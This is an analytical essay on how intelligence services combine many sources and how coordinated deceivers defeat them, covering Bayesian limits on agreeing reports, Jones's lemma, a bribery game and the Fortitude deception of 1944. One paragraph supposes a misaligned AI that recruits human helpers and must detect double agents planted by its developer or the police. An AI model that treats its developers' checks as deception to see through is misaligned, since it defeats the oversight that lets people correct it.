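# All-source intelligence against coordinated deception through many channels

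## What is all-source intelligence, and why should it make deception harder?

All-source intelligence is an assessment that draws on every kind of information a government can collect about an adversary, including spies' reports, intercepted messages, photographs, documents, newspapers and broadcasts. Combining them into one judgement is called all-source fusion. Intelligence services do it because one kind of source may fill gaps left by another, and because they hope it will protect them from lies. If an adversary has corrupted a spy, overhead photographs or intercepted radio traffic may still contradict the spy's story. This protection can fail if the adversary controls several of the sources at once.

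### From raw reports to one assessment

*What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six kinds of source for the American agencies. Human intelligence comes from people, and military attachés and officers who question people openly collect most of it, rather than spies. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted conversations or electronic emissions such as radar. Imagery includes radar pictures as well as photographs, and geospatial intelligence combines imagery with geographic data. Measurement and signature intelligence identifies an object or event by its physical characteristics. Open-source intelligence is whatever anyone can read, hear or buy, from newspapers to commercial databases. The list has no separate category for documents, since a service may get them from a spy, a battlefield or a library, but it helps to count them separately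 because they matter so much in the history of deception.

According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works*, policymakers first decide which questions matter. Collectors then gather "raw" material, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly. Specialists decode messages, translate broadcasts and put human sources' reports into a form and context that others can follow. Analysts then weigh everything together and write the finished assessment, sometimes with alternative scenarios. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-level analysts, provides separate ratings for a source's reliability and the information's accuracy. The two can differ, for example when an honest agent passes on a falsehood or a habitual liar reports a fact.

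Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) describe the same chain from the deceiver's end in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They call any link through which information reaches the target a "channel", such as a foreign newspaper he reads or his satellites, intercept stations, diplomats and spies. Monitors watch the channels, and analysts evaluate what comes in. "Gatekeepers" in the agencies and command staffs then decide how much of it to pass on towards the minister or general whom the deceiver wants to reach. A channel is controlled if the deceiver decides its content, whether or not the target knows this.

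### The vocabulary of deception

Daniel and Herbig define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". The deceiver wants the target to believe the misrepresentation and act on it in a way that benefits the deceiver. Daniel and Herbig point out that a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone.

Denial means hiding what is true. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 took American intelligence by surprise. In 2006 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was still citing them to its staff as a warning, in a newsletter that The Intercept published as *SID Sets Goal* (2018). Display means showing what is false. *FM 90-2*, the U.S. Army's manual on battlefield deception, describes how the British in the North African desert printed a map with false information about which ground was good for vehicles, and left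 it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans took the route the map recommended, which led straight towards a strong defensive ridge. Most deceptions need both denial and display, because a false picture soon fails if the target can also see the true one.

Daniel and Herbig also separate deceptions by their effect on the target. An ambiguity-increasing deception gives the target more possibilities to consider. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British raised the threat of landings at several other places in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them, so that the Germans were unsure of both place and date. *FM 90-2* gives a simple model of the effect. Suppose a defender can hold only one site and must guess which. If he sees *n* equally plausible targets, the attacker finds his chosen site undefended with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half for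 two sites and two thirds for three. In practice, a deceiver can add only so many false targets. The planners of the Sicily deception dropped several of their false threats, partly because so many would have been hard to believe and partly because Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place not under threat.

A misleading deception, by contrast, makes the target sure of one wrong answer. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and encouraged Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would precede any attack. The historian Barton Whaley, quoted by Daniel and Herbig, described the deceived Stalin as "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Such complete certainty is rare. Prudent commanders keep some resources in reserve for other contingencies, and a deception meant to mislead often only confuses the target.

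The cases also use the terms "notional" and "double agent". Something notional exists only in the deceiver's story. In 1944, for example, the British had 35 to 40 divisions for a landing across the Channel and built up a notional force of twice that number. A double agent is an agent whom one service believes it runs but whom its opponent controls. For several years German military intelligence controlled all the Allied agents in Holland and answered London over their radios. The British did not notice, even though they were doing the same to German agents in England.

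### Magruder's principle

Magruder's principle, the best-known rule of deception, holds that it is easier to strengthen a target's existing belief than to change it. *FM 90-2* takes its main example from 1944, when the Allies knew from decoded messages that Hitler expected a landing near Calais and built their cover story on that expectation. Counts of historical cases also support the principle.

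Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explained the rule from experiments on perception. In one, which he describes more fully in his chapter for Daniel and colleagues, experimenters projected out-of-focus pictures of everyday scenes, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly sharpened them. Viewers who started with a blurrier picture, or who looked at the blur for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognise it. They had apparently guessed early and then fitted what they saw to the guess. Intelligence analysts are in much the same position. They meet a problem when the evidence is faintest, have to give an opinion within days, and then receive new facts one at a time, none strong enough on its own to overturn what they have already written.

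If this is right, it weakens the case for fusion. Adding channels helps only if a contradictory report changes somebody's mind, and Heuer concluded that people usually explain such reports away well enough for a deception to survive leaks and channels the deceiver does not control. In his most extreme example, the British tried to discredit a German agent they had turned, so that their other double agents would look better by comparison. The Germans would not believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. Heuer cautioned that laboratory findings may not carry over to real decisions, and he admitted that one can rarely show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake.

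The principle also has exceptions. The Germans correctly expected a landing in Sicily, so the Allies had to change that belief. They let a corpse fall into enemy hands with forged papers indicating a landing in Sardinia, and followed it with rumours and signs of other targets. Hitler saw the intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders. Heuer advises anyone trying to change an established belief to start with evidence too strong to ignore and add support quickly, before the target can reconcile the evidence with the old belief.

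### Why many channels should trouble a liar

The usual argument for fusion, or combining sources, is that each source has limits. In a manual that the Federation of American Scientists (2018) quoted, the U.S. Army warned that no single collection capability is "persistent and accurate enough to provide all of the answers". A camera can record ships in a harbour but not the orders their captains carry. Intercepted messages may reveal the orders, unless the captains received them on paper. One collector can often detect what another misses, so an adversary who wants to hide something has to hide it in several ways.

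Display adds still more work. Daniel and Herbig imagine a deceiver who wants to suggest that no amphibious attack is near. A newspaper item places the general who would lead it somewhere else, military radio traffic falls, and photographs show ships unloading cargo when an invasion fleet would be loading. Different people have to produce these signals, each at the right time. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, write that a government needs an overall plan, coherent action by many departments, public statements that fit the story, and steps to stop accurate information from getting out. The deceiver also needs feedback on how the target is reading the story, because otherwise he cannot repair it. Even a well-made signal may arrive garbled or not at all, and the target may misread or discard it.

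Some evidence suggests that the burden is real. In England during the Second World War, the British controlled the whole German spy network, and German air reconnaissance was in decline. They never had the same advantage in the Mediterranean, where independent German agents went on sending back observations and hearsay. Daniel and Herbig judge that this made deception there harder, less precise and less predictable. The deception over Sicily still succeeded despite these agents.

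A deceiver must also stay consistent over time. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts near Chekov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them to look like research facilities from above. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, recounts that a U.S. Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by searching ten years of imagery for anomalies and changes. This success against deception was slow and came mostly from patient study of a single kind of source.

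Deceivers also know that their targets look for confirmation. In September 1944 a deception planner at the Allied supreme headquarters wrote that an enemy will act on information from one source only when at least one other source confirms it. For him, this meant that a deceiver should supply the second source as well. According to a maxim known as Jones's lemma, deception is harder when the target has more channels of information, but more believable when the deceiver controls more of them.

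### Three standards of success

Saying that fusion "worked" against a deception can mean any of three things. The target may have exposed the deception by concluding that a particular story was false and that somebody had planted it. He may only have lost some confidence in the false story, without finding the true one. Or he may have made the decision he would have made had he known the truth. Any of these can happen without the others, so the cases that follow need to be judged separately on each.

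Inspectors who checked German disarmament after the First World War uncovered violations, but this did not lead the Allies to the right decision. Godson and Wirtz relate that the Inter-Allied Control Commission never found convincing evidence that the violations were systematic. The Allies accepted Germany's mundane explanations. When the commission finished its work, a British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true". He then thanked him for lying so cleverly that the inspectors had been in a position to believe it.

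A target can also make the right decision without detecting the deception. In 1943 the Allies pretended to prepare an invasion of France for early September, hoping to draw the German air force into battles where it would suffer heavy losses and to hold German troops in the west. The Germans barely responded. Their intelligence staff had judged that the forces in Britain were too weak to attempt a landing that summer. That judgment required a sound estimate of Allied strength but no proof of a hoax.

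Lower confidence is the most awkward standard because its value depends on what the deceiver wants. It helps the target against a misleading deception, since a general who doubts the story keeps reserves for other possibilities. But in an ambiguity-increasing deception, lower confidence may be exactly what the deceiver wants, because it leads the target to wait for more information or spread his forces thin.

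Decisions are easier to observe than beliefs, but they are unreliable evidence of what anyone believed. Daniel and Herbig credit the false threats of 1944 with helping to keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. *FM 90-2* disagrees about Norway, saying that Hitler kept his troops there because he thought of the country as his "zone of destiny". It adds that the deceivers in London saw from decoded messages that the troops were staying, and wrongly took this as proof that their plan was working.

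### Why the question arises for AI

Like a military headquarters far from the front, an AI system that acts through other people and data feeds cannot see the results for itself. It may hire contractors, move money or direct machines, but it learns what happened only from messages, camera images, databases and web pages. The problem is most serious for a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, if it recruits human helpers to do what it cannot do itself. Any of these helpers may be a double agent working for the police, the developer or a rival. The same opponent might also supply photographs that seem to confirm the helper's report, and edit the records the system uses to check both. Adding channels would then give the system more material to compare, but some of it might repeat the same deception.

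## How much are agreeing sources worth if one adversary may control them all?

Analysts can use probability theory to work out how much several agreeing sources should change their minds. Suppose an intelligence staff wants to know whether an armoured division has moved to a certain port, and five sources report that it has. From past experience, the staff believes that each source is right 80% of the time, whether or not the division has moved.

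Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The staff takes its odds before any report came in and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reports are if the division is in the port than if it is elsewhere. For one report the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. If the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause, the staff can multiply their ratios together, so five agreeing reports give 4⁵, or 1,024. A staff that began at even odds would end up 99.9% sure that the division is in the port. If it began at a hundred to one against, it would now put the odds at about ten to one in favour.

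All of this assumes that the sources are independent. If the five sources heard the story from the same railway clerk, the staff really has one report, and the ratio is still 4. Language-model agents that share their evidence can also seem to confirm one another, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes. In many real cases, sources are only partly dependent. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies sources that give numerical estimates, such as the size of a force, and whose errors are positively correlated. It shows that such a group is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources, often a remarkably small one. In the simplest case, all the sources are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Then *n* sources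 are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.25, five sources are worth two and a half, a hundred are worth just under four, and no number of them is worth more than four.

### A small chance of a single controller

Errors that are correlated by accident weaken the evidence without favouring any particular falsehood, whereas a deceiver's errors favour a specific one. Let *c* be the probability that one adversary controls all the sources and makes each report the opposite of the truth. Otherwise, nobody interferes, and the sources are independent and each right with probability *p*.

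If the division is in the port, the *n* sources can all say so only if there is no adversary, because he would have made them deny it. The probability of this is (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. If the division is elsewhere, there are two ways in which all the sources could still place it in the port. They might all have made the same honest mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, or the adversary might have arranged it, which has probability *c*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

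(1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *c*].

The table gives its value for sources that are right 80% of the time.

| Sources, all agreeing | No adversary | 1% chance of an adversary | 10% chance of an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 28 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 31 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 11 | 0.97 |

With a 10% chance of an adversary, five agreeing sources are worth less than a single source that the staff could fully trust. If *c* is the chance of an adversary, the ratio can't exceed (1 − *c*)/*c* with any number of sources, because its numerator is at most 1 − *c* and its denominator is at least *c*. That limit is 9 when *c* is 10%, and 99 when *c* is 1%. Extra sources make a shared honest mistake less likely, but they don't reduce *c*.

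*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in cryptography, with no deceiver involved. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers. A computer can check a candidate with a test that passes a non-prime at most one time in four, so 64 rounds should cut the risk of error to 2⁻¹²⁸, a common standard. But a cosmic ray could flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number it receives. The paper estimates the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. The test's own error rate falls below that by the twenty-first round, so further rounds on the same machine achieve almost nothing. After 64 rounds, the true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated one. Error-correcting memory can reduce it by fixing the fault that affects every round.

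### When agreement is too good

The table also shows that, with a 10% chance of an adversary, the ratio peaks at three sources and then falls. Honest sources that are right 80% of the time often disagree. Five of them will all be correct only 33% of the time, and ten only 11% of the time, whereas this adversary's sources always agree. A long run of agreement is therefore evidence that an adversary controls the sources. If the staff began at even odds on the division and a 10% chance of an adversary, they should raise that 10% to 25% after five unanimous reports and to 51% after ten. After ten, the ratio is just below 1, so the reports count very slightly against what they all assert.

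This effect depends on how good the sources are. If nobody interferes, ten sources that are each right 99% of the time will all be right 90% of the time, so their agreement is no surprise, and the ratio is 8.1. Unanimity is more suspicious in rumours and agents' reports than in clear photographs.

The value of agreeing sources also depends on how the adversary behaves. The one described so far lies every time, so a staff that knew it was dealing with him could believe the opposite of what it heard. A more realistic deceiver has one story he wants the target to believe, whether or not it is true. He may want his enemy to think the port is full of tanks all year round. He would then also produce unanimous reports when the division really was there, so *c* belongs in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. With a 10% chance of such a deceiver, the ratio is about 3.9 for five agreeing sources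 and 2.0 for ten. As the number of sources grows, the ratio approaches 1 without falling below it, which means the reports become worthless but never become evidence for the opposite.

Knowing what the deceiver wants helps in this version. If all five sources had said the port was empty, which he would never have told them to say, their agreement would keep its full value of 1,024.

Gunn and colleagues studied this second kind of failure, in which the sources lean one way regardless of the truth. One of their examples is a police identity parade, where witnesses try to pick the culprit out of a line of people. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. Gunn and colleagues estimated from the same experiments that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that one parade in a hundred is biased,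 perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else in the line, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased parade choose him whether he is guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt rises until three witnesses agree, then falls, and never reaches 95%. If only one parade in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

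Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud's stated reason is that a court must put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Presumably a unanimous court had nobody who would look for them. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, since a unanimous vote may be a sign that something has gone wrong with the trial. They admit that judges talk to one another and so are not independent, and that their model treats bias as all or nothing.

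Another of their examples suggests what happens when control is imperfect. A laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element that shows whether it came from Britain or Italy, but some potters added the element themselves. If their additions make the test useless, repeated positive results end up proving nothing. If the additions only make it less accurate, confidence in a British origin rises, dips as contamination becomes more likely, and then climbs towards certainty, because even a poor test will settle the question if it is repeated enough. Similarly, a deceiver whose agents sometimes let the truth slip will eventually lose to a target who keeps collecting, though in wartime the target may have to act before then.

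### Scripted disagreement and free sources

Suppose four of the five sources place the division in the port and the fifth denies it. If the only danger is an adversary who makes every source agree, the one dissenter rules him out, and the staff can treat the sources as independent again. The ratio is then 64 for the four-to-one split, compared with 2.9 for unanimity, so the split is stronger evidence, as under the Sanhedrin's rule.

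A deceiver who understands this will have each source he controls contradict his story one time in five, as honest sources would. Their pattern of agreement then won't distinguish them from honest sources, so suspicion of perfect agreement no longer helps the target. The ratio is still capped, with five unanimous sources giving 8.9 and any number of extra sources unable to raise it above 9. Some deceivers may not bother to add disagreement. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses a sender who is truthful with some probability and otherwise strategic. The strategic sender aims only at people who take reports at face value, and they always find more agreement more convincing, even though a sceptic would find it suspicious.

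A source that the deceiver cannot reach makes far more difference than a dissenter he may have invented. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of an adversary who always lies, but that he can control only four of the five sources. He then gets unanimous false reports only if the fifth makes an honest mistake in his favour, which happens one time in five. This raises the ratio for five agreeing sources from 2.9 to about 14.5, or to about 69 if two sources are out of his reach. The staff doesn't have to know which sources he cannot reach, as long as it is sure that they exist.

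That calculation puts the hope behind all-source fusion into numbers, but it assumes that analysts will fairly consider a conflicting report from a source the adversary doesn't control. Heuer thought people usually explain such reports away.

Engineers have studied partial control in networks of sensors, where a central computer combines many readings without knowing which sensors an attacker has captured. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that an attacker who controls half the sensors can make the combined data worthless by reversing their readings, because any given report is then as likely to be wrong as right. A smaller share does less damage. If each sensor is right 80% of the time and the attacker reverses a quarter of them, a report picked at random is right 65% of the time, and five that agree have a likelihood ratio of about 22. *A Game-Theoretic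 Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) simulated a contest in which the defender tries to discard false readings without throwing out too many good ones. In a network of 20 sensors, each with a 20% chance of corruption, the defender reached the wrong answer only about 11% of the time.

Both results are about corruption scattered through a large set of interchangeable sensors, and the simulation assumed that each sensor was corrupted independently of the others. An intelligence service has the advantage that it can follow each source's record over the years and need not treat them all alike. But a deceiver doesn't choose channels at random, and will take over the ones the service trusts if he can.

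### Jones's lemma

People who practised deception had noticed the importance of control long before anyone wrote down these formulas. According to Jones's lemma, more channels hinder a deceiver, but "within limits" more channels that he controls help him. The lemma is named after R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff during the Second World War.

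Jones's own examples mostly support the first half. He observed that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer has to fake only a voice. The metal strips that bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes worked best when the defenders had only radar, all of it on one frequency. Naval mines were harder to fool when they checked several signals. The best ones exploded only if they detected a ship's magnetism, noise and water pressure all at once. A minesweeper could imitate any one of these fairly easily, but a decoy that produced all three would have to be almost the same as a real ship.

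In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, Jones compared an intelligence service to a human head, which learns about the world through sight, hearing, smell and touch. The service tries to open as many channels as it can, while its opponent blocks some and sends false signals, "preferably consistent" ones, through as many of the rest as possible. Jones advised the service to add channels and also to make each one more sophisticated, so that a forged signal would be less likely to match a real one. The second piece of advice is easy to overlook because the lemma mentions only the number of channels.

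The Bayesian model helps explain the phrase "within limits". If the target believes his sources are independent, each controlled channel multiplies the odds he gives the lie by four, so five channels multiply them by 1,024. In that case, the only limit is the deceiver's resources. If the target allows for a 10% chance that the deceiver controls every source, his confidence peaks at three agreeing sources and falls with each one after that. The best number of channels for a deceiver therefore depends on how suspicious his target is.

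Such a target can also try to check whether his suspicion is justified. By December 1943 Jones and his colleagues had established that Germany was building the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, and Britain asked the United States for help against it. The American chiefs of staff wondered whether the Germans had planted the evidence to distract Britain from preparing the Normandy landings. They agreed to help if someone of their choosing could examine all the work behind the British assessment. They sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, who according to Jones was convinced within an hour of entering the office. The V-1 attacks on London began the following June. More agreeing reports would have done little to settle the Americans' doubt, since a deceiver could have produced those too. Robertson could check *c* in the model directly, by looking at how the British had obtained the reports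 they already had.

The lemma is now part of American doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls it "Jones' dilemma" and adds a complication for the deceiver. Commanders normally want to jam the enemy's radios and shoot down his reconnaissance aircraft, but these may also be the channels that carry the false story. Planners have to leave some of them working, and any channel they leave open might also carry the truth.

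### What it costs to corrupt an informant

Neither the lemma nor the Bayesian model explains where *c* comes from. An adversary decides whether controlling the channels is worth the effort, and his target can try to guess what he decided. *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, a 2011 conference paper by Fuchs and Khargonekar, models this as a game between a drug boss and the police.

The boss must hide his drugs in either a community centre or his own warehouse, and the police can raid only one. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the police. The boss wants them as low as possible.

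| | Police raid the centre | Police raid the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the centre | 4 | 3 |
| Drugs in the warehouse | 1 | 5 |

The best result for the police is to find the drugs in the warehouse, where the boss can hardly deny that they are his. The worst is to raid a community centre that has no drugs in it and anger the public. Hiding drugs in the centre is more trouble for the boss, but he can more easily escape conviction if the police find them there.

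If the police have no information, each side has to be unpredictable. The boss's best plan is to use the centre 80% of the time, and the best plan for the police is to raid it 40% of the time. The average outcome is then 3.4, the baseline value, which the police can always secure by ignoring whatever anyone tells them. If they always knew where the drugs were, the boss would choose the centre and accept an outcome of 4, because the warehouse would give him a worse outcome of 5. Fuchs and Khargonekar call 4 the safety value, since he can hold the police to it however much they know. Good information is therefore worth at most 0.6 to the police in this game.

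The game then adds *n* informants who know exactly where the drugs are and report it truthfully unless the boss bribes them. Each bribe costs him *b*, which also counts as a gain for the police because he can't spend that money on more drugs. Both sides know the price of a bribe and how accurate the informants are.

If bribes are cheap enough, the boss's best plan is to hide the drugs in the centre four times out of five and in the warehouse the rest of the time. He bribes nobody when he uses the centre, so the informants truthfully name it, and he bribes all of them to name the centre when he uses the warehouse. The police therefore hear *n* people name the centre wherever the drugs are. The likelihood ratio of the reports is 1, and the police learn nothing from them, even though the informants would be infallible if the boss left them alone.

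The police still do slightly better than 3.4, but only because the boss pays *nb* in bribes one time in five, which adds *nb*/5 to the average. Fuchs and Khargonekar call this amount the "Jones' cost". They also define a "Jones' ratio" of 3/(*nb*), where 3 is the difference between the 4 that the boss can always settle for and the 1 he gets if the police believe the false story. When the bribes total more than 3, the ratio is below 1, and the boss gives up deception, hides the drugs in the centre and accepts the safety value.

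Suppose there are 25 informants. If each bribe costs 0.2, bribing them all would cost 5. Jones' ratio is then 0.6, the boss doesn't try it, and the police get the full 4. If each bribe costs 0.01, bribing them all would cost only 0.25. The ratio is then 12, and the value of the game is 3.45, barely above the baseline. At that price, when all 25 informants name the centre, the police raid it 45% of the time, compared with 40% if they had no informants. Deterring the boss would take more than 15 informants at the higher price and more than 300 at the lower.

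Fuchs and Khargonekar also solved the game numerically for networks of 1, 5, 15 and 25 informants who make mistakes. At a price of 2 per informant, deception was worth paying for only against a single informant. At 0.2, the boss deceived the police when the informants were fairly inaccurate, but stopped doing so against the larger networks as their accuracy improved. At 0.01, he could keep the value close to 3.4 even against many highly accurate informants.

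How well multiple channels protect the target therefore depends on both their number and what each one costs to corrupt. Ten more informants from the same street who would all take the same small bribe add very little, and one whom the boss can't afford to bribe may be worth more than all of them. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that check a web page by reading its code and looking at a screenshot. An attacker who controls the page may control both checks, so designers can't rely on the small number they get by multiplying the two error rates, which assumes the checks fail independently. They also have to make each check harder to fool.

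### What the price leaves out

A deceiver usually risks or gives up more than money. The U.S. Army warns planners that every additional falsehood gives the enemy another chance to notice contradicting evidence. It also advises them to save their best means of deception for an occasion that justifies the risk, because a means may be worthless once used. A service that runs a double agent risks losing him when he passes on a lie, and it may also have to let him send true information to keep his reputation.

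The game omits most of this. A bribed informant always lies as instructed and never goes to the police. A real boss risks exposing the whole scheme with each person he approaches, so approaching 25 people could deter him even if the bribes were almost free. The boss in the game also knows how the police will reason about the reports, whereas a real deceiver needs feedback to find that out. The game is played only once, so nobody builds up a reputation or learns from an earlier lie. Fuchs and Khargonekar left repeated games for later work. Their police are also perfectly rational. They know the price of a bribe, work out what the boss will do and discount the reports accordingly, so he can never push their outcome below 3.4. Real targets can do worse. If the police took a unanimous report at face value and always raided the centre, the boss could move the drugs to the warehouse every time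 and leave them with an outcome of 1, plus whatever he spent on bribes.

Some channels are far harder to corrupt than others, so the most important assumption here, that every informant is equally hard to corrupt, fails in practice. Forging a radio message takes an operator and a transmitter, but fooling a camera over a harbour may take a fleet of dummy ships. Corrupting one channel can also make others much easier to corrupt. Jones described a channel as a chain of links, and gave the example of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where intercepted messages passed from radio operators to codebreakers and then to editors before anyone could use them. If several channels share a link, an adversary can corrupt them all by capturing it. Adding human agents can take even less effort. Once a service controls an agent whom the enemy trusts, it can have him recruit notional sub-agents,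 who only need to be invented, as the British did on a large scale before the Normandy landings.

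## Did many sources protect the Germans before the Normandy landings?

Before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, the Germans had agents in Britain, radio intercept stations, reconnaissance aircraft and informants in neutral capitals. Much of what they collected pointed to a powerful army group in south-east England, waiting to cross to the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast nearest to Dover. Some of that army group did not exist, and the rest was going to Normandy. Donovan (2002), in *Strategic Deception*, says the Germans believed the story partly because it reached them through several "independent and trusted" sources. The sources looked independent to the Germans, but the Allies decided what the agents reported and what the false radio networks transmitted, and had some influence over what German aircraft could photograph.

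### The false story

The American and British chiefs of staff approved Bodyguard, the overall Allied deception plan for 1944, on 20 January. Donovan lists its five main claims: the Allies hoped to defeat Germany by bombing alone; they would attack Norway in the spring; they would also attack the Balkans; the Soviet Union would not begin its summer offensive until July; and an invasion of France would take at least 50 divisions, which the Allies could not have ready before the middle of July.

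Fortitude was the part of Bodyguard that dealt with north-western Europe. Fortitude North threatened Norway from Scotland, and Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais. The planners of Fortitude South had little room for invention, because the preparations were too big to hide and the range of Allied fighters confined the landing to the coast between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. According to Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), they could only try to make the Germans expect the attack later and farther east than it would come, and then, once the troops were ashore, expect a heavier one in the Pas de Calais. Masterman, an Oxford historian, had chaired the committee that supervised Britain's double agents, and he wrote the book as a secret report in 1945.

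The heavier attack was the job of the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG. In late April the Germans thought that its commander was General Omar Bradley, which was a problem because he was about to lead American troops into Normandy. As The Cipher Brief recounts, two double agents reported in May that General George Patton had replaced him. Around D-Day FUSAG was to have two armies, the fictitious British Fourth Army and the real American Third Army, which would not leave for France until about a month after the landings. When the Third Army left, another fictitious army would replace it.

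The deception story presented Normandy as a diversion, so it could still be believed after the landings. Handel (1987), in *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War*, calls this a double bluff and describes how the British had used it against the Turks in Palestine in 1917, when they presented their main attack, on Beersheba, as a feint to cover an attack on Gaza. A defender who believes such a story expects a feint where the main attack will come, so he will hold back his reserves even after that attack has started.

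### What each channel carried

MI5, the British security service, controlled every German agent in Britain. Tavares (2001) reports in *Operation Fortitude* that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, sent 21 agents ahead of its planned invasion of England. One killed himself, and the other 20 surrendered or were captured. The Abwehr had made them easier to catch by telling new arrivals to contact agents already in the country, all of whom were working for MI5.

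The most famous double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He had begun on his own in Lisbon, using a guidebook and a map to write reports for the Abwehr about England, which he had never visited. By 1944 he was in London and had 27 sub-agents, all invented. Brutus was Roman Garby-Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer whom the Germans had captured, recruited and sent to England, where he promptly offered to work for MI5. Both men mostly reported the locations, badges and movements of military units. Masterman explains that a German staff officer wanted facts from which to draw his own conclusions and had little use for an agent's guesses.

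Lesser agents supplied supporting details. Tate, who was supposedly a farm worker, stayed in Kent and reported the railway arrangements for taking FUSAG to its ports, claiming to have got them from a railway clerk. Treasure, who spent her weekends in Bristol, reported seeing hardly any troops moving in the south-west, where the real invasion force was gathering. But the planners trusted only the best agents with the main story, and at one point they wanted to use only Garbo. If the Germans realised that an agent was lying, they could use his false messages to work out the true target.

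Radio operators imitated the traffic of armies that did not exist. Donovan describes how a small staff in Edinburgh Castle used this method to simulate a British Fourth Army of 250,000 men for Fortitude North. They began transmitting on 22 March and had the whole network running by 6 April. Three days after they started, a German fighter strafed the castle. This may have been a coincidence, or German direction-finders may have located the headquarters. British officers could not alter the reports of the German intercept service, but they could control the radio traffic it intercepted.

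The Germans also flew reconnaissance aircraft, but British fighters had some control over which of them got through. The Royal Air Force patrolled over real ships in the Firth of Forth, on the east coast of Scotland, and occasionally let a high-flying German aircraft photograph them. Scotland was hard for the Germans to reach, so the deception planners there relied mainly on radio and agents. The deceivers also used dummy landing craft, which could mislead the Germans only if an aircraft came to look at them.

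Diplomats contributed to Fortitude North. In late March the British called their minister in Stockholm home for consultations and drew up new demands on neutral Sweden, including the right for Allied aircraft to refuel there. These moves were meant to convince the Germans that an attack on Norway was close. The British also banned foreign embassies from sending uncensored mail or enciphered telegrams, after long resistance from the Foreign Office. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes an official account that called the ban "an unprecedented and extraordinary measure". The ban probably mattered as much as many of the lies, because the deceivers could not control what a neutral diplomat would report after seeing the troops in the south-west.

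Fortitude North reached the Germans by most of these routes, but few Germans believed it. Foreign Armies West (FHW), the German army staff branch that assessed the western Allies, reported on 3 April that a large invasion was imminent and that only western Europe was a possible target. On 19 April it judged operations against Denmark and Sweden highly unlikely. The German historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, who quotes these reports in a chapter in Handel's edited volume, adds that FHW noticed reinforcements in Scotland and so could not rule out an attack on Norway. The Germans still sent no more troops there. They had 13 divisions in Norway in October 1943 and 13 in May 1944, when they withdrew their tank units.

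### Did two agents do most of the work?

Colonel Roger Hesketh ran the section at Allied supreme headquarters that passed the Fortitude story to the Germans through double agents. After the war he compared the agents' messages with captured German documents. According to T. L. Cubbage, who reviewed Hesketh's long-secret history for Handel's collection, Hesketh found 208 passages in German intelligence summaries that he could trace to agents under MI5's control. Brutus supplied 91 of them and Garbo 86, together 85% of the total, while Tate supplied 11.

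Hesketh's count shows that Brutus and Garbo mattered far more than the other agents. It cannot show that agents mattered more than radio, because it excludes passages based on radio intercepts, and FHW may have printed some of the agents' reports because an intercept seemed to confirm them. The count therefore only partly supports the view, sometimes found in writing on Fortitude, that a few double agents did nearly all the deceiving while the radio traffic and the dummies achieved little.

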